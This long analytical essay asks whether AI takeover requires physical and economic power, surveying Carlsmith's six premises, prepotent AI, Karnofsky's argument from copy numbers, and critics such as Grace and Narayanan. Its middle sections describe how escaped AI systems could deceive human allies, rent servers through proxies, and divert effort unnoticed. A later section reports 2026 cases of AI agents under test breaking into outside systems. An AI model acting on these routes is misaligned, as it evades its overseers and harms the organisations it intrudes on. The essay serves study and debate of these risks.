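# Whether AI takeover requires power over the physical world and the economy

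## What the claim says and why the case for AI risk depends on it

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, and people can no longer take it back. Much of the debate about it concerns motives, including whether developers can build advanced AI that does what they intend and whether AI with other goals would seek power. The debate also rests on an assumption about ability, called the capability premise, that some advanced AI systems would be able to reshape the world disastrously if they acted to do so. If the premise is false, AI with bad goals could still cause accidents and crimes, some of them terrible, but people would still be able to deal with it.

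Alan Turing raised this worry before the field of AI had a name. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (1951), he thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He described no step between superior thinking and control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried in 1960 more about speed than about intellect. He imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere, they had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential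 Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes both men in introducing its own attempt to define dangerous ability precisely.

### Ability apart from motive

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, states the premise without assuming a particular motive. In an essay that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he claims that AI could defeat all of humanity "if (for whatever reason) it were pointed toward that goal". By defeat he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody. He explicitly excludes subtler harms, such as AI leaving the public less well informed.

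The argument for AI risk also needs a premise about motive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the usual argument into four steps: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of those will have goals that conflict with human goals, some of the misaligned ones will seek power, and their power-seeking will disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. A critic can reject one step and accept the others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the premise about motive. He separates the claim that power would help agents with many different goals from the much stronger claim that such agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds the leading arguments for the stronger claim unconvincing. Money would help him with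 many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. If he is right, humanity could live alongside AI systems that are able to take over without ever losing control to them. A critic could also accept that AI systems would try to disempower humanity but deny that they would be able to.

An AI's ability to take over tends to get less scrutiny than its motive, and some work on takeover assumes the ability. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) stipulates that the artificial general intelligence (AGI) it discusses can disempower humanity. This is a fair way to ask what such a system would do, but it leaves open whether anyone could build one and how it would prevail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its case for the danger on the expectation that AI's total cognitive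 capabilities will far exceed humanity's. It leaves the detailed case to other writers, though an argument is still needed to show how cognitive capability would lead to control.

The premise is also a stronger claim than warnings about misuse require. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that fears of accidents and misuse rest on different assumptions about what AI can do than fears of AI with its own goals. A terrorist who uses an AI system to help design a pathogen supplies the intention, the laboratory and the physical labor. An AI system acting against everyone's wishes would need its own intention and a way to obtain the laboratory and the labor.

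### Four outcomes

Writers use "takeover", "defeat" and "catastrophe" for events that would demand very different amounts of power. It helps to keep four outcomes apart:

1. Serious damage: AI systems do harm on the scale of a great disaster, or well beyond it, while people remain in charge.
2. Control of governments and armed forces: AI systems direct the institutions that command force, openly or through human figureheads, but people might still win control back.
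3. Control that people cannot reverse: humanity has lost the power to decide for good, even if everybody survives and lives comfortably.
4. Human extinction with the AI systems surviving.

These outcomes are ordered roughly by how much each requires of the AI systems, but they need not happen in that order. For example, a pathogen could kill billions without any AI system first controlling a government. The condition that the AI systems survive is important because a system that killed the people who run its power stations would soon stop working unless machines could do their jobs.

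Takeover means AI control that people cannot reverse. Disempowerment is broader and means that people lose the ability to decide what happens to them and to the world. Neither requires human extinction. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without any seizure of power, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this newer hypothesis of gradual disempowerment with the conventional accounts, in which AI systems seize control quickly.

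### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call AI with dangerous ability "prepotent AI" and define it by two conditions. First, deploying the system would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that it should end. Changing the form the transformation takes does not count as stopping it.

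The unanimity condition makes the second clause very strict. If people could switch an AI system off by all agreeing to, but never do agree, the system is not prepotent, although the result might be just as bad. Prepotence therefore depends on what humanity could do at its best rather than on what governments would manage. But Critch and Krueger define "AI system" broadly, as any collection of automated decision-making units, and they do not assume that the units cooperate or have a common maker.

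Each of three categories of AI contains the next. Transformative AI, a term from Open Philanthropy, roughly means AI that causes a vast change, which people might still be able to halt or undo. Prepotent AI causes a vast change that people can no longer halt, though they may still be able to steer it. Unsurvivable AI is prepotent AI that creates conditions in which humans cannot live, and once it is in use, people can no longer prevent their extinction. Critch and Krueger use "misaligned" only for unsurvivable AI, which is narrower than the usual meaning of a system whose goals conflict with what its developers or people in general want. An AI system could also enter a narrower category after its release, for instance by becoming prepotent while in use.

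Prepotence and takeover overlap but are not the same. If AI transformed the world unstoppably, but people welcomed the transformation and continued to steer it, the AI would be prepotent without having taken over. AI systems might also conceivably gain permanent control of the world's governments while leaving the physical Earth much as it was. That would be a takeover, but it arguably wouldn't meet the first clause of the definition of prepotence.

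Critch and Krueger think such AI is possible because there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at controlling an environment as physics allows. They then name three abilities, any one of which might be enough.

Technological autonomy is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new and independent research. A system with this ability might build prepotent AI, or might become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific activity in the physical world until people could not contend with it, much as other animals cannot contend with human industry. Replication speed is the ability to self-replicate and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. A virus can similarly destroy a large animal as a side effect of copying itself. The virus is not smarter than its host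 in any natural sense, and it only has to get past the immune system. Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. The precedent offered is the part that one man's speech and writing played in bringing about the Holocaust.

None of the three requires general superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid that concept. Superintelligence may well be enough for catastrophe, but they think a system with only some of a superintelligence's abilities could be extremely dangerous.

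This widens the range of AI worth worrying about, but it does less to show that such AI can exist. Replication "too quickly for civilisation to intervene" is prepotent by definition, so the open question is whether any machine could replicate that fast. The rest of the argument relies on imperfect analogies. A virus uses host cells that already contain the machinery to copy it. The Nazi regime depended on millions of willing people, and other countries' armies destroyed it within twelve years, so it shows how far persuasion can reach but was well short of an unstoppable change.

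### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to set out the whole argument and put a probability on each part is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy (Carlsmith 2021). Carlsmith considers systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and have models good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

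An AI system has advanced capabilities, in his sense, if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. The system may consist of many smaller ones, as long as together they more or less fully automate the tasks. He does not require human-level AI or superintelligence, and he admits that his standard is low enough that some systems that meet it might pose little threat even in aggregate. He adds that a system that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best human organisations with the best technology, which may include AI that works as intended. Technological autonomy in Critch and Krueger's sense is a much higher standard, because the comparison is with everyone's combined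 effort.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, how likely the same six premises were to be true. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) reports their median answers. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
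|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
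| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith counts misbehaviour as a disaster once it does a trillion dollars of damage, in 2021 prices. He cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. On those figures, the pandemic cost the United States sixteen times his threshold, yet people stayed in charge of the country. The fourth premise is therefore about serious damage, and the whole step from there to control that people cannot reverse depends on the fifth.

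Multiplying his six estimates gives the total:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Multiplying the probabilities of all six premises gives a chance of about 5% of existential catastrophe by 2070. The probabilities of the five premises other than the fifth multiply to about 0.128, so the total is 0.128 times whatever probability one gives to the fifth. The total is about 1.3% if that probability is 0.1 and about 11.6% if it is 0.9.

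Every factor in a product affects the total this way, but informed people disagree especially widely about the fifth. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their largest relative gap from him was on the fifth premise, disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. Using their figure and keeping the rest of his lowers the total to about 0.6%. Their own estimate for the whole argument was 1%, several times the product of their six medians. Carlsmith did not move far toward their view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven.

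He is also uncertain about his own numbers. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high estimates for each premise. In May 2022 he raised his original estimate of 5% to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises. Reaching 10% by changing only the fifth premise would require raising it from 40% to about 78%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already called the 5% estimate much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

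### What the fifth premise combines

That 40% combines two judgements, so it isn't an estimate of the capability premise alone. Carlsmith writes that the success of a bid for power depends on both the system's absolute capability and the strength of the opposition. He expects future opposition to be stronger than today's, with better monitoring and other AI systems on the human side. Early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. But he also considers that capabilities may rise too fast for institutions to learn, that cautious actors may lose out to reckless ones, and that misaligned systems may behave well until the odds favour them.

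Someone who thinks AI will be enormously capable and governments very alert could therefore arrive at 40%, and so could someone who expects moderately capable AI and sleepy governments. These two people agree on the number and disagree about nearly everything that would help in deciding what to do. (Thorstad mentions a further complication: philosophers such as Adam Bales distinguish several senses of "disempowerment", and the worst of them may not be the likeliest.)

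Public arguments about AI risk divide along similar lines. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that disputes over existential risk came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, and knowledge to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure would allow no second chance. Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, but their dispute is about how strong the AI would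 be and how well people could respond, two questions that Carlsmith's fifth premise combines.

Ability also affects what evidence people will see. Carlsmith notes that a system that plans well is less likely to try to take power if it expects to fail. If no attempts have been seen, that could mean AI systems don't aim to take power, or only that none of them yet has the means to do so.

### The forms the power could take

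"Able to reshape the world" could mean several different things. AI systems that ran factories and robots might use them to build more of both, until they produced more physical goods than people could match. If machines could also do the mining, power generation and repair that computers depend on, AI systems would no longer need human workers. They might kill people directly, with engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or armed drones. People survive only within a narrow range of conditions, so AI-run industry might also harm them unintentionally by using up the land, water and air they live on. AI systems might change what people believe, want and feel, so that nobody resisted. Or they might control so much production and finance that people had to accept their terms, or disrupt both badly enough to cripple any response.

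Carlsmith observes that an AI system's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want, so takeover may not require drastic measures.

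## How intelligence could become power, and what limits it

An AI system is software running on computers that belong to somebody. To control anything else, it first has to produce something useful, such as a plan that works or a new invention. It also needs a way to act on the world, which could be money, people it hires or deceives, access to other people's software, or machines it can operate. It then has to use these means to get hold of things that matter, such as power stations, weapons or the obedience of officials, and keep them when people try to take them back.

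The chain from intelligence to power can break at any step. A highly intelligent system with no channel for acting on the world can only give good advice. If a system takes over a data centre and loses it three days later, the incident may be expensive, but people still control their future.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers", abilities in which an AI system might vastly exceed people. Holden Karnofsky recaps them in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the essay that contains his definition of defeat:

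- Intelligence amplification: doing the research that leads to a better AI system, and eventually to one with extraordinary abilities.
- Strategising: making better plans than people could imagine, and attempting nothing that people might detect and stop.
- Social manipulation: exploiting human psychology to get people to do things.
- Hacking: breaking into software across the world.
- Technology research: developing weapons that are quick and cheap to build but can overpower human armed forces.
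- Economic productivity: quickly making great wealth for itself or for human allies.

Hacking, manipulation and economic productivity are ways of acting on the world, so the list covers more of the chain from intelligence to power than the word "cognitive" suggests. Intelligence amplification stands out because a system good enough at AI research could use that skill to acquire the other five.

A weakness of the list is that it describes each ability by its results. A system that can break into software everywhere has a channel almost by definition. This leaves open whether greater intelligence would give a system that ability, and how much greater it would have to be.

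### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks AI systems could defeat humanity without superhuman abilities. He argues that even if a system could do only what a person can do working remotely from a computer, enough copies working together would put humanity in danger.

There could be a great many copies because training an AI system, the process that creates it, takes far more computing than running it afterwards. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing transformative AI would need. Assuming that such AI arrives around 2036, he puts training at 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

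10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and around 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. These comparisons leave out the hours worked, and a copy that ran day and night would work more than four times as long each year as a full-time employee.

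Karnofsky regards this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Their number might then reach billions.

The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio between the computing used to train the AI and the computing needed to run each copy. If a copy took ten times as much computing to run, the computing used for training would support 30 million copies. If training took a thousandth of the computing and each copy took the same amount to run, it would support 300,000, about the staff of one very large company. So the less computing it takes to train human-level AI, the fewer copies its training hardware could run, although more developers could then build such systems. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. He says that her central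 estimates together would give an even larger population, but at a later date.

The AI population would also have to put enough of its effort into taking power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, treats the amount of AI thinking as an empirical question that the usual argument skips. She writes that AI systems only slightly more capable in total than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. She adds that the outcome depends on the share of AI thinking that goes into taking power. Most of it might go into the work that people assigned, but a small share of a huge population's effort could still be large. If 300 million copies could each divert a thousandth of their effort without anyone noticing, that would equal 300,000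 copies working full time on their own project.

### From many copies to control

People could switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. The systems would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers, do research and build equipment without being shut down.

He suggests several ways AI systems could get a headquarters. They might recruit human allies by deceiving or threatening them, or by promising to treat them well afterwards. The allies could rent the buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see ordinary human property. Systems inside a company might exploit weak security and appear to do useful work while using the company's servers for themselves. If armed forces had already put AI systems in charge of drones and other equipment,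 the systems might defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government that would. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky thinks this could happen even if people were cautious and ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's computers. Anyone who could rent a lot of computing power could then create a lot of AI, a situation he describes with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped system might copy itself to a few servers, find a few human helpers and earn money to rent more servers, and to an outsider it might look like a small investment firm.

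A familiar objection to takeover scenarios is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't protect people if the systems coordinate against them. Another familiar objection is that people would see warning signs and respond. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too, and that people go from not fighting to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

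The reply about the balance of power depends heavily on Karnofsky's assumption, made for the sake of argument, that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. If half of the 300 million copies worked for people instead, humanity would have 150 million tireless defenders who understood the attackers very well. The argument from numbers makes it plausible that AI systems could form a force on the scale of a civilisation, but the outcome would depend on how many of them were on each side.

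### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more sweeping case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They treat intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes, and they expect machines to become far better than people at both. They argue that people can foresee losing a conflict with superintelligence without being able to describe how it would go. Similarly, a beginner playing the best chess program can be sure of losing but can't say which moves will win the game for the program, because that would require playing as well as the program does.

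This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody has laid out a convincing plan for an AI takeover. It also makes the claim hard to test, because a doubtful step in any particular scenario doesn't count against the conclusion.

The chess comparison assumes a fair start. Both players begin with the same pieces, see the whole board and play by rules that neither can change. A program with only a king can't beat a full set of pieces, however well it calculates. In a conflict with AI, people would begin with nearly all the pieces, including the land, the armies, the courts and the ability to shut down the data centres. The comparison therefore works only if superior intelligence could make up for that disadvantage, or if people had already given AI control of these things.

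Soares has also explained why he thinks losing would be fatal. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, he said that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. He was describing what would follow once AI systems had control, and the argument that they would gain it is in the book.

### Whether intelligence gave humans their power

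People often support the capability premise by comparing species. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and decide what happens to them, so something more intelligent than humans would decide what happens to humans.

The idea that human power came from intelligence alone doesn't fit the history very well. People had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they had farms, let alone factories. Most of the growth in human power came in the last few thousand years, and it accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, when people's innate intelligence can hardly have changed much. But the stock of knowledge, tools and institutions that each generation passed to the next kept growing.

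Grace illustrates the difference by imagining Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from a great deal of intelligence, nearly all of it other people's. A machine that only matched one clever human and had to start from nothing would be in Alice's position.

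She argues that anyone who expects a system somewhat smarter than one person to invent better weapons by itself is comparing an individual with a society. Her example is the Manhattan Project, where about a hundred thousand people worked for several years to build the atomic bomb, even with von Neumann's help. By her estimate, the expectation is therefore wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

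Grace gives much of the reply herself, noting that AI systems wouldn't start from nothing because they could read most of what people have written down. She guesses that they would also be better than people at absorbing that information and at coordinating, which would put them in an even stronger position than a simple comparison of intelligence suggests. Brains matter too, since human brains have about three times the mass of chimpanzee brains, and culture on the human scale needed language and teaching, which chimpanzees largely lack. One commenter in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* ranks passing on knowledge among the most important changes from chimpanzees to humans. The commenter thinks AI could well be much better at this than people, but doubts that the improvement would matter as much as the change from barely accumulating knowledge to accumulating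 it.

The culture objection is strongest against scenarios in which a single system outthinks the world in a few days. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because he describes a society of AI systems. If human power came from many minds sharing what they learn, then 300 million AI copies that could exchange knowledge easily would have that source of power too.

Some of society's knowledge is hard to reach from a computer. People learn by copying habits and working beside each other, and a factory incorporates ideas that its owner may never have seen written down. This tacit knowledge matters most for running an industry without people. Society also decides what its members may do, so a 21st-century genius can be a president, an employee or a prisoner. Grace expects AI systems to sell their work through the economy, as people do, but the wages would probably go to the companies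 that own the systems. A system with no income, property or legal rights would have to get its share of society's power some other way.

### Intelligence and authority

The distinction between intelligence and power is central to "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded thinking about advanced AI, and they propose using capability and power instead (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system can be extremely capable and have very little power if the people who run it tightly limit what it can act on.

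In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a similar view by questioning his earlier definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone pointed out to him that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, then the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate. More generally, Patel thinks power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

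Some evidence about people fits this. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of domination. Elected representatives are somewhat more intelligent than average, with a lot of overlap. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in world affairs.

Grace doubts one objection to using evidence about people, that they differ little from each other compared with how far AI might surpass them all. She notes that in chess, the gap between the worst and best players is about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between random moves and amateur play is, by rough guesses, somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points. On those figures, human players span a large part of the range from random moves to the best human play. One game can't settle the matter,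 but this example makes it harder to dismiss the evidence about people on the grounds that they are all alike.

A better reason for worry, from Patel's own essay, is that capable people make each other more productive. This is why average IQ is strongly related to how well nations do, even though individual IQ is only modestly related to individual income. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet a Britain full of people like him built a global empire. A reader commented that scientific understanding, social skill and authority usually belong to different people, whereas thousands of nearly identical AI copies could combine them in pursuit of one set of goals. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, which is a route to power that requires no scheming.

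AI systems could also exercise power through people who already hold it, such as a president who follows their advice or fears their threats. Karnofsky lists political leaders and the heads of AI companies among the people whom AI systems might threaten. This kind of power is fragile, because an adviser who falls out of favour quickly loses it and officials may refuse orders that seem strange. To keep it permanently, an AI system would have to avoid discovery or ensure that being discovered didn't end its influence.

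Of Grace's examples, the corporation is the hardest to reconcile with the capability premise. A large company can do far more than any individual, pursues its own goals, seeks influence, and has interests that differ from the public's. If "corporation" replaces "AI system" in the usual argument for AI risk, the conclusion seems to be that companies will end human control of the future. Companies cause serious problems, but people mostly keep them in check. Grace mentions possible reasons: corporations consist of people, they may not be smart enough, and they may not pursue their goals coherently enough. The first matters most for the capability premise, because a company that tried to overthrow humanity would need its employees to take part. AI systems that could do the employees' work would remove that protection.

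### How much room there is above human ability

Even the best possible player can't beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, because people already play it perfectly. Greater intelligence helps only where there is room to do better. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, Narayanan names three kinds of limit on human performance. People play chess worse than computers because they can't calculate enough. In writing, he considers the limit intrinsic to the task. In medical research, people lack knowledge that thinking alone can't supply. More computing removes only the limit on calculation, and he argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

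On this basis, the 2025 essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people with simple automated tools at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both skills matter for takeover because forecasting makes plans reliable and persuasion gets people to act.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, objects that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing pushed people towards the best possible forecasts, so it would be strange if they had reached the limit. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the right comparison is between AI and people who have data, training and tools, including AI tools, so an advance in AI can improve both sides. They think suitably trained teams with fairly simple software already forecast nearly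 as well as the available evidence allows.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, grants that benchmarks can mislead and that new technology spreads slowly, especially where safety is critical, but argues that they still understate AI's impact. Showing that people change their minds in an experiment wouldn't be enough to disprove Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, since those people haven't necessarily acted against their own interests.

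Even if the predictions fail, people with good tools will be stronger opponents than people without them. Grace makes the same point about an artist with an image generator, who may work nearly as fast as an independent AI artist. But this protection lasts only as long as the tools work for their users, so it depends on which side the other AI systems would be on, a question that Karnofsky's stipulation leaves out.

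### Knowledge that needs experiments

A very intelligent system might learn a lot from very little data. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quoted this in a comment as an example of overstating what intelligence alone can achieve.

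Yudkowsky allows that Newton's theory might still be the leading hypothesis after three frames. This is an important concession, because Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost exactly the same fall for an apple, so no amount of thought about the frames could show which is right. Intelligence can suggest which observations would distinguish the theories, but someone still has to make them. For example, the theories disagree about how much starlight bends near the Sun, which astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919.

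The time research spends on things other than thinking could limit how much AI speeds it up. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, half of it thinking and half of it waiting for cells to grow, patients to recover and side effects to appear. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the drug would still take five years, so progress would be only twice as fast. If thinking took up 90% of the time, progress would be ten times as fast. The largest possible speedup is one divided by the share of time that isn't thinking. Grace imagines a brief golden age of science that is "lightning fast" only in fields where thought was the main obstacle, which she says is not the case in medicine.

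Narayanan extends the point to AI's own skills. He argues that systems have learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which depends on people putting them to use. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. For the same reason, he and Kapoor doubt that AI systems could reach superintelligence by improving their own design. In the newsletter, they write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better design can't remove them.

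A large population of AI researchers could shorten the wait for experimental results but not eliminate it. They could run many experiments at once, choose more informative ones and find unnoticed results in old data. In mathematics and software, a test may take seconds. But they couldn't find out within a week what a substance does to people over ten years.

The more serious reply is that a bid for power might need hardly any new science. Stealing money, breaking into computers and deceiving officials all rely on existing knowledge. AI systems could also wait, as they do in Karnofsky's scenario, behaving mostly well while people, for their own reasons, build more of them and give them more to do. People might even run the necessary experiments for them. The slowness of experiments is therefore a strong argument against a takeover within days of the first superhuman system, but a much weaker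 one against a takeover that takes twenty years. The extra time helps people only if they use it to find out what the systems are doing.

### The limits of prediction

Some things are unpredictable for any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two states that look the same today become completely different later. In the standard example, weather simulations forecast well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

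Better instruments help surprisingly little. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the initial error is *e*, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, then it lasts

*T* = 2 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate divides *e* by 1,000. Since 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, the forecast lasts about 20 days longer.

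| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | about 7 |
| 1,000 times | about 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | about 40 |

Each further thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. More computing can't overcome this limit, because the measurements never contained the missing information. The table probably overstates these gains for the real atmosphere, since very small disturbances tend to grow faster than large ones.

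If societies and human minds are partly chaotic, long and elaborate plans will fail however clever the planner is. Individual neurons behave chaotically in some conditions, but scientists don't know whether, or how far, this makes a whole person unpredictable. If it does, even a superintelligence couldn't precisely control somebody's behaviour over months.

An agent that can observe and act as it goes doesn't need to see far ahead. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path through a long game, but can keep it in play by watching it and nudging it back to where the flippers can reach it. If errors double every two days, they grow by only about 41% in one day, so a controller that measures the situation daily and has the means to correct it can keep the error small indefinitely without forecasting 20 days ahead. Similarly, people build roofs and store grain to cope with weather they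 can't forecast long in advance.

Steering requires the controller to stay in contact, because errors can grow quickly when they aren't corrected. An error that doubles every two days grows about a thousandfold in 20 days. The controller also needs enough force to make corrections, and it may face opponents who are steering in the other direction. Steering is particularly hard to do in secret, because every observation and every correction is another chance for someone to notice. A hidden system would therefore have to leave mistakes uncorrected or risk being discovered, whereas a system acting openly, with people's permission, could steer freely.

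Chaos makes it impossible to foresee every human response months in advance, but AI systems could still be much better than people at acting under uncertainty. People face the same limits, and an army that can predict events three days ahead has a great advantage over one that can predict only one day ahead.

### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Until recently, the question of how an AI could turn its intelligence into a way to act on the world was mostly explored through thought experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). In September, an agent in training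 at OpenAI again reached an outside service, the Press Trust of India reported that month.

These cases show that AI systems don't need bodies, bank accounts or human accomplices to affect computers that their developers never meant them to touch. They also count against the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, because these agents were still in testing or training. If a system can get out at that stage, slow adoption by businesses and governments offers less protection than the normal-technology view suggests.

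The cases provide much less evidence about lasting control. The agents ran on hardware that their developers owned and could switch off, and OpenAI stopped the affected training run in September. Nobody has reported that any agent acquired the kind of secure base Karnofsky describes, with its own servers, income and human protectors. Breaking into a computer also gives an intruder only what that computer controls, and only until the owner notices and fixes the breach.

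On July 20, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. That was soon enough for agents that weren't trying to set themselves up anywhere else, but a week might be far too long to wait with a system that was copying itself to other people's servers.

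## Building an automated industry

The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 reached only other computers. People still do much of the work of making factories, power stations and weapons. AI systems that are inexpensive to run could increase physical output, first by telling people how to work better and later by controlling robots that do the work instead. If the robots also built more robots, the number of human workers would no longer limit how much an economy could make.

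In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that factories can usually double physical capital (buildings, machines and equipment) within a few weeks to a few months. Nobody can double the number of workers that fast, and machines without workers stand idle, so economies grow mainly through innovation and take about fifteen years to double. If machines could replace almost all factory workers, Hanson argued, the economy might double every month or so. Other writers now use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth in physical output that comes from automated factories and robots building more factories and robots.

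*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the Industrial Revolution plausibly took off because new technology let producers rely less on land, which had always limited them. AI could similarly let producers rely less on labour, but according to the essay, current data provide little evidence of how close this is.

### Three stages

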